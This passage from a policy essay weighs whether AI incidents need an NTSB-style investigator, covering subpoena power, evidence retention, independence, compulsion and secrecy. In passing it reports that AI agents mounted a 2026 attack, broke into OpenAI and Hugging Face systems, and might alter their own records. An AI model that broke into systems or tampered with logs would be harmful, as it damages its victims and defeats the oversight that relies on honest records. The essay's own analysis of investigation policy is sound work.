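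These inspections are meant to check whether the developer obeyed the order, so they might not extend to why the model misbehaved. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Sol might qualify, but an unreleased research model has no revenue. The bill might therefore not cover the internal model responsible for most of the attack, unless the final text treats that model as part of a larger commercial system.

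### How air crash investigators work

Advocates of a dedicated investigator often point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation and some other transport accidents. It can subpoena records and witnesses, take testimony under oath, enter the scene of an accident and examine wreckage. It determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, which regulators and companies may reject. It cannot fine anyone or order a change to an aircraft.

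Few outsiders understand an aircraft as well as its manufacturer's engineers, so the Board invites companies to take part in investigations as "parties". An airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union might supply technical staff, who work in groups led by the Board's investigators. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The parties may propose conclusions, but the Board writes the report. They need the Board's permission to release information from the investigation.

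In August 2026, METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI decided what they could publish. Under the Board's system, investigators would have chosen the questions, and OpenAI's researchers would still have explained the data to them. Hugging Face could have joined as another party, letting the investigators compare its logs with OpenAI's transcripts.

US law also bars litigants from using the Board's reports on probable cause in lawsuits for damages. The aim is to separate learning from blame, so that people have less reason to dispute a report's wording. But litigants can still use the factual reports by the Board's investigators, and a company's own records do not become secret just because the Board has seen them. Under the same rule, an AI company would still have to worry that a transcript could end up in court.

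The party system has its own conflicts of interest. In 2000, the research organisation RAND published a study of the Board, which warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits might try to influence the investigation. The Board defends the system on the grounds that it controls the inquiry and can remove a party. In December 2010, an American Airlines jet ran off a runway in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and the airline's technicians downloaded data from the flight recorder before handing it over. The Board removed the airline from the investigation, although it found that nothing was missing or altered.

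### Where the comparison breaks down

Many people usually know about a crash within minutes, but an AI incident can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 did. An AI board might therefore not know there was anything to investigate. It would need a reporting requirement with a lower threshold than California's, as well as its own tips from victims and researchers.

Accident investigators can also take control of the wreckage. In an AI incident, the agents might still be attacking, so it would be dangerous to bar everyone from touching the evidence until a board arrives. The board could instead require developers to record what they change and, where it would not delay containment, to copy disks and logs before cleaning a machine.

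The volume of evidence is another difficulty. A flight recorder stores a limited set of measurements in a format that investigators know in advance. In an AI case, a subpoena for every relevant transcript might produce more text than an agency's staff could read, and an agency with no computing budget could end up relying on the developer's model to find the important passages.

Even the NTSB depends on companies to keep good records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later the Board's chair told senators that Boeing could find no record of staff opening the panel at the factory, and had kept no security video from that time. The Board could still establish that the bolts meant to secure the panel were missing, because it had the panel and a photograph Boeing staff had taken in the factory. In 2025 it blamed the accident on Boeing's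 inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers.

If a developer lost its transcripts, an AI board would have nothing comparable to examine. It could learn from Hugging Face's servers what the agents had done there, but almost nothing about why. The Board gets useful flight data partly because federal rules require airliners to carry recorders. A law specifying what AI developers must record, and requiring them to keep those records where agents cannot alter them, may matter as much as the power to demand the records afterwards.

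Independence would be harder to arrange than subpoena power. Congress fully separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the officials who regulate transport. Ferguson, by contrast, both runs the FTC's investigation and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. An AI board would also need a statute to protect its members from dismissal, since the government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

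### The dispute over compulsion

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who supports the FRONTIER Act, told the New York Times that he could not be sure the July attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. In the same article, republished by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, argued that the August inquiry covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself probably showed more about how severe the incident was. An investigator with legal powers could have examined that break-in without OpenAI's agreement.

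Opponents worry that compulsion would make people less candid, and there is good evidence for this from ordinary data breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people working in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down their findings, because someone suing the company might obtain the report. This makes it harder for the company to learn from the breach. But OpenAI's lawyers were already directing outside experts in July 2026, before the FTC had sent any demands. The threat of lawsuits exists even where no investigator has special powers, so an inquiry whose conclusions litigants can't use might help.

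Companies might also volunteer less information. Anthropic has published several reports about its own incidents. In October, on the day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic warned investors in that filing to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Other companies may decide it is safer not to search their own records too closely. That would be a strong objection to relying on penalties alone, though a duty to search and report would at least make it risky not to look.

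Aviation suggests that compulsory and voluntary systems can coexist. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. These reports complement the NTSB's investigations. NASA does not punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A similar arrangement for AI could encourage reports of near misses while leaving serious attacks to an investigator with subpoena power.

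Critics also doubt that government has the expertise. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the minimum and no longer competing to do better. He was mainly criticising a power to shut models down, and his argument applies better to audits against a fixed standard than to an inquiry into a particular attack. But a lack of expertise is a problem for any investigator. Article 92 partly addresses it by letting the Commission appoint independent experts, who could use its legal powers without joining its permanent staff.

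The hardest objection to dismiss is that the government might fail to protect the secrets it collects. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, through which Homeland Security would issue orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. The system held security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken these documents, but warned the plants that the hackers might have had access to them. A government archive of model weights and working attacks would be an even more attractive target.

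Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, replied in the New York Times article that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Officials could limit the danger by reading sensitive records on the developer's premises, as METR did, and copying only what they needed. A statute would then have to specify who decides what leaves the building, a decision OpenAI kept for itself in August.
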